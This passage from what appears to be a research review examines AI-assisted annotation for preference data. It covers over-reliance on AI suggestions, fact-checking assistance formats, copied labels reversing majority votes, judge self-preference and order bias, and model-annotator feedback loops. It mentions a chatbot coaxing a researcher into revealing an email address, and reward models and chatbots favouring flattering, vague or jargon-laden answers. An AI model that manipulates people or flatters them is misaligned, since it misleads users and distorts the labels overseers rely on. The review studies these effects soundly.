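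Agreement between annotators does not reveal whether they have accepted wrong suggestions, just as it does not reveal labels copied from a chatbot. In Fort and Sagot's experiment, agreement corrected for chance rose from 0.947 without suggestions to 0.983 with the good program. The weaker annotator had improved, but shared errors would also have raised the figure. Beck and colleagues therefore warn that studies that judge pre-annotation by agreement may overestimate its quality.

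### From emission tables to preferences

*Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck's 2025 dissertation, distinguishes objective annotation, in which annotators look for a true label, from subjective annotation, where disagreement can reflect real differences between people. An emission figure, for example, is either right or wrong. A preference comparison often involves both kinds of annotation. If a response to a worried tenant cites a section of a housing act, that section either exists or doesn't, but annotators can reasonably disagree about whether a short, cautious answer or a longer one would serve the tenant better.

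Where there is no correct answer, a project can't count missed errors, but it can measure how far suggestions move its annotators. It could suggest A to a random half of them and B to the other half. If 75% of the first group and 55% of the second choose A, the suggestion has shifted the share choosing A by 20 points, whichever response is better. To separate automation bias from anchoring, the project could attribute some suggestions to another annotator, as Goulas and colleagues did with marks.

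Suggestions may strongly influence annotators on matters of taste, because an annotator can check a suggested emission figure against the table but can check a suggested preference only against her own impression. Crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) readily adopted a model's suggestions on subjective questions, and experiments on choice blindness have found people defending choices they never made. But a person with definite tastes may find it easier to ignore a suggestion about style than one about accounting rules she barely understands.

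The finding about effort probably carries over best, because survey researchers have repeatedly seen people learn which answer leads to more questions and avoid giving it. When an annotator chooses between two responses, rejecting a suggestion of B already supplies the correction, A, so disagreeing need not take more effort than agreeing. It does take more if the project asks for a written reason only when she overrides the suggestion. Such a rule would push labels towards the model's choices, even though it might look like sensible quality control.

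Preference annotators often work from long guidelines that change frequently, and someone who has misunderstood a guideline is unlikely to notice when a suggestion breaks it. Neither careful reading nor a warning about automation bias will solve that problem.

Early errors may have a larger effect in a real project. Ten tables take about ten minutes, while professional annotators may use the same tool for months and learn where it fails. In Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff's *Pre-annotation Matters*, annotators who labelled text in an Alsatian dialect adapted their effort to how good the suggestions seemed. The emissions experiment also didn't test experts, people tired at the end of a long shift, or contractors who could lose their place over a bad review. Such a contractor may accept a doubtful suggestion because a mistake feels safer if the project's own tool made it too.

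The suggestions in the emissions experiment were also just numbers with no explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when a suggestion comes with reasons, as it can in a critique.

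## Which forms of assistance help without misleading?

The safest form of assistance that researchers have tested gives annotators evidence without a conclusion. In a large fact-checking study, annotators judged more accurately when they saw quotations that an AI had found on the web, and they did no measurably worse when the AI's verdict was wrong. Annotators who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict made mistakes by following them. But the quotations stopped helping once annotators had more practice, and the study tested factual claims, not preferences.

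### An AI that checks facts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of experiments at Google DeepMind using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might state that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the reference label.

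The researchers trained a version of Gemini to check the same sentences. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations as evidence, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out the runs with formatting errors (about a third), and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict. For example, if 24 of 40 runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with 60% confidence. These scores tracked the AI's actual accuracy fairly well.

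The AI's verdict matched the reference label on 87.7% of sentences, while the 475 people from Prolific who checked them without help averaged 75.1%. But the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower are a hard test for assistance, because the AI was right on only 60.5% of them, while a majority vote of the annotators was right on 71.3%.

### Ten ways to show the same work

The researchers then compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked alone. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output, from the search results alone up to the full reasoning with a verdict and confidence score. The last group saw a debate made of two complete outputs with opposite verdicts. Everyone could also search the web themselves.

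The table shows how often individual annotators were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What annotators saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the separate results for right and wrong verdicts.

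Annotators who saw the reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right and far worse than unaided people when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Shah and colleagues had warned in Google DeepMind's safety plan that people who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it. Quotations helped less when the AI was right, but they were the only format that raised overall accuracy by more than chance could explain.

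For wrong verdicts, the difference between 64.0% and 61.5% could easily be chance, so the experiment found no sign of harm but can't rule out a small amount. Quotations could also mislead, since the AI selects them and may leave out a source that contradicts the rest. But a wrong verdict can rest on good evidence. If the AI finds a page with the correct date and misreads it, an annotator who sees only the quotation may get the answer right. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted sentences by the final verdict, without checking whether the evidence behind it was sound.

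Removing more of the output did not help. Annotators who saw search results without selected quotations were right 68.7% of the time, and those who saw the debate 64.9%. Neither group's accuracy differed measurably from that of unaided annotators, whether the AI's main verdict was right or wrong, so people may have ignored what they saw. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest format, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

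In an earlier experiment with similar results, 80 crowdworkers relied too much on a model's explanations when these were wrong (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*). Showing them explanations both for why a claim was true and for why it was false reduced this overreliance, but people did not do significantly better than with ordinary search results.

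People also seem to want the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 crowdworkers could open the documents behind an AI's verdict. They overwhelmingly named these documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong, though they opened them less often when they also had a written explanation. Where the evidence appears probably matters too. The paper cites a study in which people clicked on links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time, so a project that offers links alone may get little benefit from them.

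However, every assistance format in the Google DeepMind study slowed annotators down, and the formats with quoted evidence were among the slowest. Annotators may have been reading the linked pages, which is presumably what a project wants, but the project has to pay for the extra time.

### When reasoning does help

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations worked best on one task. Eighty people answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from an AI that was right on six of them. Those who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, and those who also saw its explanation scored 72.5%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the explanation were right 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who didn't.

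A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. She can find a bad inference in the explanation by rereading the question, whereas she needs other sources to check an explanation of a factual claim. But each LSAT group had only 20 people, and no group worked unaided, so the experiment can't show whether a wrong explanation was worse than no help.

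In the same paper's experiments with visual puzzles, explanations did not improve accuracy. In one, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and fell to 48.8% after the explanation, although they had become more confident. Annotators' confidence is therefore a poor basis for choosing a format.

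### Dividing the items between people and the AI

Hybridization uses the AI's confidence score to decide whether the AI or a person labels each item. The Google DeepMind study uses the AI's verdict for the 1,638 sentences with confidence above 62% and human verdicts for the other 280.

The AI was right on about 1,682 of the 1,918 sentences. About 169 of those were among the 280, which leaves 1,513 correct verdicts on the other 1,638, or about 92%. The overall result then depends on who labels the 280:

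| Who labels the 280 | Right on the 280 | Right on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 169 (60.5%) | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| People without help | 200 (71.3%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |
| People with quotations | 237 (84.5%) | 1,750 (91.2%) |

The paper reports 91.3% for the last row, and the difference is due to rounding. Both human rows use majority votes. Voting raised accuracy a great deal, since individual annotators with quotations were right only 75.1% of the time. If five such annotators made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time, so these annotators must still have shared some mistakes.

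Even if people labelled all 280 sentences perfectly, this method's overall accuracy would reach only 93.5%, because the AI mislabels about 125 other sentences with high confidence and nobody checks them. With quotations, those sentences account for about three quarters of the remaining errors.

Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. The basic finding doesn't depend on that exact number, because a range of cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone.

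*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead researcher, found a much smaller gain. The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception, and compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people from Prolific. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9%. Hybridization reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to tell whether the 0.4-point gain over the model alone was real.

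People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence scores did little to identify which ones. On questions about deception, the scores were no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Adjusting the scores can't fix this, because they contain no useful information about which answers are right.

People and the model made different mistakes on some of these questions. In one set of conversations, people noticed when a chatbot was coaxing a researcher to reveal an email address, while the model detected suspicious links. Assigning each kind of threat to either people or the model, depending on which detects it better, might work where relying on confidence fails, but this pattern comes from only a few examples.

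Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance on questions where the model had low confidence. One showed people the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Nearly all of the reliable gain came from questions that the model had answered correctly. When its main answer was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers call this over-reliance because people adopted a wrong suggestion 61% of the time. But people with this assistance did no worse than people without help, so the result does not meet the stricter definition of over-reliance that Jain and colleagues use.

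In the other, the model split each question into smaller ones and passed the uncertain ones to people. This seemed to help with questions that required looking up several facts. It did not help with questions about deception, because the model split up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about it. For example, people might be asked about gardening advice when the real issue was whether the chatbot giving it was behaving suspiciously.

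### Annotators improve with practice

The gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may not be due to quotations alone, because the two groups of annotators also differed in experience. The unaided votes came from the first experiment. The researchers had opened the experiment with quotations to everyone who had taken part before, so that they would get enough votes per sentence.

A later wave allowed a fairer comparison. By then, many people in the pool had practised on this task or similar ones. Unaided annotators were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than the less practised group had been with quotations. Some of this improvement may have come from weaker annotators dropping out, since the paper compares whole groups and doesn't follow individuals.

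Quotations made no measurable difference for these annotators. Hybridization reached 90.3% when they worked unaided and 90.5% when they saw quotations. When they saw everything, including the reasoning, verdict and confidence score, their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences fell from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Most of the apparent two-point gain may therefore have come from practice. Hybridization still worked, because people remained better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. But a project that tests an assistant on new recruits and then leaves it on could make experienced annotators worse. To detect this, the project would have to keep some of them working without the assistant.

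### Judging first and seeing the advice second

If seeing a verdict too early misleads annotators, they can record their own choice first. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing, because they interrupt a quick reaction and make people think. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three forcing designs with simpler kinds of AI help in an experiment with 199 crowdworkers, and found that forcing significantly reduced over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing has a drawback, because people also relied less on the AI when it was right.

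In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested whether it matters if people make their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's recommendation. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan for each, along with a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a deliberate error. One group answered before seeing the recommendation and could then revise their answer, while another saw the recommendation first.

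When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.91 times as high for people who judged before seeing it as for those who saw it first. If 40% of the advice-first group had been right, for example, about 56% of the judge-first group would have been. When the advice was good, the judge-first group's odds were 0.82 times those of the advice-first group. That difference was not statistically significant, but a sizeable loss remains possible.

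Whether judging first is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose it raises accuracy from 40% to 56% on bad advice and lowers it from 70% to 66% on good advice. If half the advice is bad, as in Yan's experiment, overall accuracy rises by about 6 points. If only a tenth is bad, it falls by about 2. The drop on good advice could be due to chance, so overall accuracy might not really fall. But an experiment with a lot of bad advice will make judging first look better than it would be with a good tool.

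In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) report a similar pattern among radiologists. Participants who had to give a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer over each case, so the common objection that this step adds time did not apply. However, they were also less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with the AI.

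People can still anchor on an AI's suggestion after making their own judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made numerical estimates on their own, then later made new ones with an AI's advice. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's number, whether or not that improved their answer. The effect was stronger under time pressure, which many annotators face.

Another option is to show advice only when it contradicts the annotator. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this with people deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. When the AI contradicted them, people kept correct answers about 84% of the time and wrong answers 41% of the time. Overall, they did not perform significantly differently from people who always saw the advice.

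A project can also use the AI as a final check on finished work. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people who marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings counted them more accurately when the AI came in at this later stage, but most still wanted its help from the start. Preference annotators may also dislike waiting for the AI's help, even if waiting produces the best labels.

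Of these experiments, the most relevant to preference annotation may be one about online reviews, because it measured opinions. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries influenced people most when they came before the reviews, especially if the summaries were negative. People who read the reviews first often didn't change their opinion at all after seeing the summary. If the same holds for annotators, showing them AI help only after they have read the responses would protect their own taste, but a useful warning about Response B could come too late to change their minds.

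Regardless of these results, having annotators judge before they see the tool's advice is useful because the project can save both choices, which records their initial view and shows how often they changed their minds. The tool may still influence the first choice, since annotators may have picked up its habits from earlier items, but that choice is much closer to their own judgement than the second.

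### Confidence scores, warnings and bonuses

Displayed confidence scores, which should help annotators judge when to be careful, did not protect them from wrong verdicts in the Google DeepMind study. All 280 sentences had scores of 62% or less, which the display labelled "low". Annotators who saw a verdict with its score still did significantly worse than unaided people when the verdict was wrong. With the verdict alone, the drop was not significant, but that doesn't prove that adding the score made things worse.

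Scores may work better on other tasks. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people who saw the probability of each possible answer corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% for those who saw a written explanation. The difference was just short of statistical significance. On the LSAT questions, probabilities did not improve overall accuracy.

Written warnings didn't stop annotators from over-relying on the AI's reasoning and verdicts either. Jain and colleagues told assisted annotators during training that the AI made mistakes and that they should be critical of it. They also put a warning above its output on every item and added a note to the verdicts saying they could be wrong. The study had no comparison group without warnings, so it is unclear whether the warnings helped, but a project can't rely on a warning to make a leading format safe.

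A large bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance among annotators who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. The bonus in the emissions experiment was small, but Jain and colleagues offered one equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. It did seem to help unaided annotators on the sentences that the AI got wrong, where their accuracy rose from about 61% to 67%.

### From facts to preferences

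All the Google DeepMind results depend on reference labels, which most preference items lack. Without them, if an assistant persuades an annotator to choose a longer answer, there may be no way to tell whether she has noticed a real advantage or adopted the model's preference.

The findings apply most directly to the factual part of a comparison. In the deposit example, the project could show the annotator the official list of sections in the housing act, without saying which response is better. She could then see that the section cited in Response B is not on it. That would probably be safer than a critique that ends with a verdict. But someone still has to decide which claims to look up, and one-sided evidence could distract her from flaws elsewhere, just as a critique can.

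An annotator can't learn from a quotation whether a worried tenant would prefer a short, cautious answer or a longer one. An assistant that tries to give her evidence about this will end up giving her an argument, and the experiments provide much less reason to think that arguments are safe.

Hybridization is even harder to apply to preference annotation. The confidence score in the Google DeepMind study measures how often the AI gives the same answer when asked again. On factual claims, this was a fair guide to accuracy. On questions of taste, a model that always chose the longer answer would score 100%, even if most people preferred short ones. The project would then send people only the items on which the model had no clear preference, so they would never see the ones where its preferences differed most from theirs.

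## Do labels move toward the model's own judgement?

Labels move towards a model's judgement when annotators see its suggestions, sometimes a long way. In an experiment at MIT, majority votes matched 40% of a model's suggestions when annotators had not seen them, and more than 80% when they had. The task was tagging conversations, and nobody appears to have measured the same shift in preference labels. But arithmetic shows that copied preference labels can reverse a majority vote, and that collecting more votes then makes the result worse. The shift could fade or build up as each model advises the annotators who train the next one, depending largely on how many annotators still judge for themselves.

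### An experiment with suggested tags

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara registered their hypotheses before collecting any data for *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, the MIT experiment. The 410 people they recruited through Prolific made over 7,000 annotations. Most read excerpts from group conversations in New York in 2022 about the pandemic and vaccination, and chose which of 20 tags applied to each excerpt, such as "Employers" for a speaker whose job had influenced a decision about their health. Five people tagged each of the 200 excerpts, and the researchers kept a tag if at least three had chosen it.

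One group worked without suggestions. Three others saw GPT-4's tags, one group in a line of text headed "Suggested tags", one in the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI", and one as options already highlighted on the form. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and again with GPT-4 on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

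The table shows how many of GPT-4's suggested tags for the New York excerpts the annotators also chose:

| How many had to choose the tag | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions. Highlighting the tags in advance produced the most unanimity. People found suggestions labelled as coming from an AI about as helpful as unlabelled ones.

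The suggestions saved no time. Annotators spent 54 seconds on an excerpt when they worked alone and between 66 and 79 seconds when they saw GPT-4's tags. Only the assisted groups had to answer a question about how good the suggestions were, which probably took some of the extra time, so the experiment doesn't show that suggestions slow people down.

Assisted annotators on the New York excerpts also felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. Annotators failed 11.6% of the check questions hidden among the excerpts, with no significant difference between groups. Nearly everyone in an earlier test had agreed on the answers to these questions, so they could detect inattention but not a subtle misunderstanding. The added confidence is therefore weak evidence that the tags were better.

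GPT-4's text suggestions changed the tags enough that a health department could draw quite different conclusions about New Yorkers. Unaided annotators applied the tag "Basing decisions on data" to four of the 200 excerpts, which made it the rarest of the three personal motives on the list. With the suggestions, annotators applied it to 19, and it tied for second.

It is harder to say which set of labels was right. With 20 tags to consider, people working without suggestions probably missed some that applied, and the suggestions may have reminded other annotators of them. An annotator choosing between two responses has no long list to remember, so this part of the shift might not apply to preference labels. Crowdworkers may also be easier to influence than specialists, although *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports a large shift among expert annotators, whose labels matched a model's 43.9% of the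 time without suggestions and 71.5% with them.

### Marking a model against its own suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara then used the annotators' tags as an answer key for the models. They scored each model by F1, the measure Li and colleagues used for their detectors, where 1 is a perfect match.

The same GPT-4 tags scored 0.47 on average when compared with the labels of unaided annotators, but 0.79 when compared with those of annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Both scores rose only because the labels used to grade the models had changed. GPT-4's largest increase, from 0.20 to 0.76, was on a tag for health education and support from community organisations.

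The same thing can happen when a company tests a reward model or an AI judge on held-out preference labels. If the annotators consulted a related chatbot, the test partly measures how well the tested model agrees with the chatbot. Using suggestions from a different developer's model may not solve this. When the researchers scored Llama against GPT-4's tags, it got 0.62, well above what either model scored against tags from unaided people.

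### How far copying moves the labels

The size of the shift follows from three numbers. Let h be the share of people who would choose Response A on their own, m the rate at which the model chooses A, and c the share of labels that annotators copy from the model. A label can favour A because an annotator judged for herself and chose A, which has probability (1 − c)h, or because she copied a model that chose A, which has probability cm. Adding the two gives the rate the project observes:

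$$q=(1-c)h+cm$$

Subtracting h from both sides gives q − h = c(m − h), so the recorded rate q moves a fraction c of the way from people's rate h to the model's rate m. If people choose the longer of two answers 55% of the time, the model chooses it 80% of the time, and annotators copy 30% of their labels from the model, the longer answer will be chosen in 62.5% of the labels.

The formula assumes that whether an annotator copies is independent of what she would have chosen. It also needs a separate c for each kind of item, since annotators probably copy more on long and difficult ones. When the project itself shows suggestions, c is the share of choices that those suggestions determine.

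Applied roughly to the experts in *The LLM Effect*, the formula gives a high value of c. Copied labels always match the model's and other labels match 43.9% of the time, so the experts' 71.5% match rate is what we would see if they had copied about half of their labels. They may instead have read every suggestion and sincerely found many of them good.

Preference labels alone aren't enough to work out c, because honest annotators with different tastes could produce the same observed rate. Working out c also requires knowing h, which means having some people judge the same items unaided.

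### When more votes make the result worse

Suppose that a project takes a majority vote on an item where 60% of people prefer A, the model prefers B, and each annotator has a 40% chance of copying it. A copied label never favours A, so the chance that any one label favours A is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The chance that A wins the vote is then:

| Number of annotators | Nobody copies | 40% copy the model |
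|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.07 |

A majority vote amplifies any lean in the individual labels, so extra votes help A win only while each label is more likely than not to favour A. Once copying pushes that chance below one half, extra votes make B more likely to win. Collecting five labels per comparison then costs five times as much as collecting one and wrongly picks B more often.

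Random clicking by the same 40% would do less harm, because each label would still favour A with probability 0.56. A would win a majority vote about 61% of the time with five annotators and about 73% of the time with 25, so paying for more labels would still help.

A fairly small share of copied labels can reverse a close preference. Suppose a share h of people prefer A, the model prefers B, and a share c of labels are copied from the model. The majority label switches to B when (1 − c)h falls below one half. If 60% of people prefer A, this happens when more than a sixth of labels are copies. If 90% prefer A, it takes more than 44%. If the model also prefers A, copying makes A win more often, so the harm depends on how often the model and the majority disagree.

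Here too, agreement between annotators is a poor way to detect copying. In the 60–40 example, two random annotators agree 52% of the time when nobody copies and 54% when 40% do. A quality report would therefore show a slight improvement even though the result had reversed. If 80% copied, agreement would reach 79%, and A would win about one in 70 five-person votes.

Agreement between annotators can also fall. If 90% of people prefer A and 40% of annotators copy a model that prefers B, agreement drops from 82% to about 50%. A sudden drop on items that people used to find easy is therefore worth investigating for chatbot use before the project attributes it to careless annotators.

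### What models like that people don't

Labels move toward the model's judgement only where it differs from people's. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such differences in five features of chatbot writing: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite that version without the exaggeration. They compared the two rewrites with each other, which kept the general effects of rewriting out of the comparison.

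For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the majority choice counted. Four reward models and three commercial chatbots (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also judged the answers. Averaged over the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Exaggerating a feature tended to make people slightly less likely to choose an answer (average correlation −0.12), but it made a strong reward model more likely to choose that answer (correlation +0.36).

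The gap varied a lot by feature. People and reward models both favored lists, and their choices conflicted on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority's more than half the time.

Annotators who want help will ask a chatbot, so the results for the three chatbots matter more. The chatbots differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were split roughly evenly. If annotators copied 30% of their labels from a chatbot that chose the flattering answer 80% of the time, the data would show a preference for flattery of 59% instead of about 50%.

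In the deposit example, a bias towards longer answers would shift copied labels towards Response B. A bias towards vague answers might shift them towards Response A, which makes fewer specific claims. The exaggerated rewrites were probably more extreme than ordinary answers, and the chatbots date from 2024 and early 2025, so a project would have to repeat the test with the models its annotators use.

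### Models that prefer their own writing

A model may also favour text because the model itself wrote it, which researchers call self-preference. This is hard to measure, since a good model may choose its own answer because the answer is better.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for answer quality. They collected answers to 100 questions from 20 models, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers measured how often each model chose its own answer in both orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own.

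Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. An earlier paper, *UDA* (2025), also found that some models overrate their own answers, by as much as 90% on one benchmark, while others underrate them.

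Yang and colleagues intended the subtraction to remove general tastes in style, but it mainly corrects for how often a model's choice changes when the order of the answers changes. A model that writes long answers and tends to choose long answers would still appear to favour itself. The answers also may not have been equally good, since other models had scored them. On deliberately difficult cases, three human experts agreed with those scores 79.8% of the time on whether two answers were equal. The cause may not matter much for an annotation project, because labels copied from such a model would favour writing like its own either way.

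*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour others from the same family. It used four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and no model judged its own answers. Qwen's answers were the strongest, so the Qwen judge could prefer them without favouring its own family. The researchers therefore compared different judges on the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 percentage points.

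Judges from all four model families were biased towards their own family's answers, by 3.4 points for Llama and up to 8.4 for Gemma. The bias did not shrink when the researchers accounted for human preferences on 248 of the comparisons. Familiarity may partly explain it. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per word, as text from other families, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated bias by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, because answers from the same family may share other features that make the judge more likely to choose them.

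Self-preference matters less when both responses in a pair come from the same chatbot, as they often do in preference annotation, because a bias towards that chatbot's family helps both. It matters more in datasets that compare models from several companies. Suppose a company asks annotators whether its new model beats a competitor's, and some of them secretly ask the company's own chatbot. A bias of six or seven points could create an apparent lead, but only if most of the annotators copied the chatbot's answers.

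The same experiment revealed a larger problem with copying, because the judges' verdicts often depended on the order of the answers. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the winner changed 55.4% of the time. The judges chose whichever answer came first in 77.8% of judgements. Researchers can ask in both orders and discard contradictory verdicts, but an annotator in a hurry will probably ask only once. If everyone pastes Response A first, the copied labels will share a bias towards A that is unrelated to the content of either response. The judges were open models from 2024, and current commercial chatbots may be more consistent.

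### When the model advises the next annotators

Annotators may consult a chatbot trained on the preference labels of earlier annotators. Whether the shift grows depends on how the model's preference, m, changes from one generation to the next.

Suppose that people's tastes stay fixed and each new model learns to choose A exactly as often as its labels favour it. The new model's m is then (1 − c)h + cm, where the m in the formula is the previous model's. For example, suppose 60% of people prefer A, the first model chooses A 90% of the time, and annotators copy 40% of their labels. The next three models then choose A about 72%, 65% and 62% of the time. With each generation, the gap between the model and people shrinks to a fraction c of its previous size, so copying slows the correction, but the gap still disappears as long as some annotators judge for themselves.

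When asked which response is better, a real chatbot picks the one it rates higher nearly every time, even if it only slightly favours it, so its answers don't usually match the split among people. If 60% of people prefer A but the model always picks B, and 40% of labels are copied from the model, only 36% of labels favour A. The next model then also picks B, and so does every model after it. If only 10% are copied, 54% favour A and the next model switches to A. The switch happens when less than one-sixth of labels are copied, the same threshold as in the majority vote.

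For cases between those two, suppose training multiplies the labels' distance from 50% by g. If two loops start with different models, each generation multiplies the difference between the models by c × g. If that product is below 1, both loops end at the same place. If it is above 1, the difference grows until the models can't become any more extreme, and each loop's starting model may determine where it ends. With 40% copying (c = 0.4), the loops would converge if g were 2 but not if it were 3.

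Nobody appears to have measured g across real generations of annotators and models, but there is evidence that training can exaggerate a preference in the data. In a sample of the preference data used to train Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. The reward models favoured jargon far more than people did.

### If people's tastes change too

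Years of reading chatbot answers may also shape what annotators consider good writing. Even their unaided judgements would then not be wholly independent of the model, although the discussion so far has treated their tastes as fixed.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of one way this could go wrong. Many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person combines her own measurements with the AI's stated belief, and the AI learns from everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier views, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from the resulting beliefs.

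If there are N − 1 people, the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, the group is certain to settle on a false value when

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

At or below that threshold, the group converges on the truth. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 in each direction are enough to cross it. But Qiu and colleagues note that people usually give each individual less weight as a group grows. If the AI gave each of 100 people a weight of 0.01, the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves.

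Qiu and colleagues found mixed evidence from actual use. In real conversations with ChatGPT, the variety of ideas in people's messages dropped after some new versions were released but rose in other cases. Neither result comes from annotators, and their theory concerns questions with a true answer, such as whether a law exists. But they do point out that developers treat preference data as independent of the model when it may not be, which matters for RLHF.

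Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a loop in which people choose their favourites from a model's outputs, the model trains on those favourites, and people's tastes drift towards what the model produces. If the model trains only on those favourites, one kind of output can come to dominate once it has a large enough initial advantage. In an experiment with an image generator and simulated users, the share of aeroplane pictures rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds when the users initially liked aeroplanes, and cat pictures came to dominate when they initially liked cats.

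When real photographs made up 90% of each round's training data, the mix of pictures stayed close to even, whichever kind the users had initially liked. When they made up half, the loop did not collapse, but four less favoured kinds of picture each fell from about 10% of the mix to between 5.9% and 7.7%.

Wei and colleagues prove that enough outside data always leads to a single outcome, but their proof requires an extreme amount. Even if users chose almost at random, less than a sixth of the data could come from the loop. For users as decisive as the simulated ones, the limit is about one part in ten billion. They describe these limits as worst cases and say that a larger share from the loop is safe in practice, which the experiment supports. The proof therefore shows that outside data can stabilise such a loop, but it does not give an annotation project a usable estimate of how many unaided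 judgements it needs.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* contains a short loop of this kind within a single project. Human labels guided a model's labelling, and the resulting reward model then helped select further data with no more human supervision. As a safeguard, a second reward model, trained only on verified human labels, also took part in the selection. This second model can keep the loop close to the original human judgements, but it adds no evidence of how people would judge new kinds of response.

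### How this differs from model collapse

"Model collapse" usually refers to training on generated text or images, though people sometimes use the term for this loop too. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as a decline in performance as successive generations of models train on more and more AI-generated data. One sign is that models lose rare material first, because generated text seldom contains it (*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, 2025). Even specialists use the term loosely, and *Position* (2025), a paper about its use, counts eight definitions.

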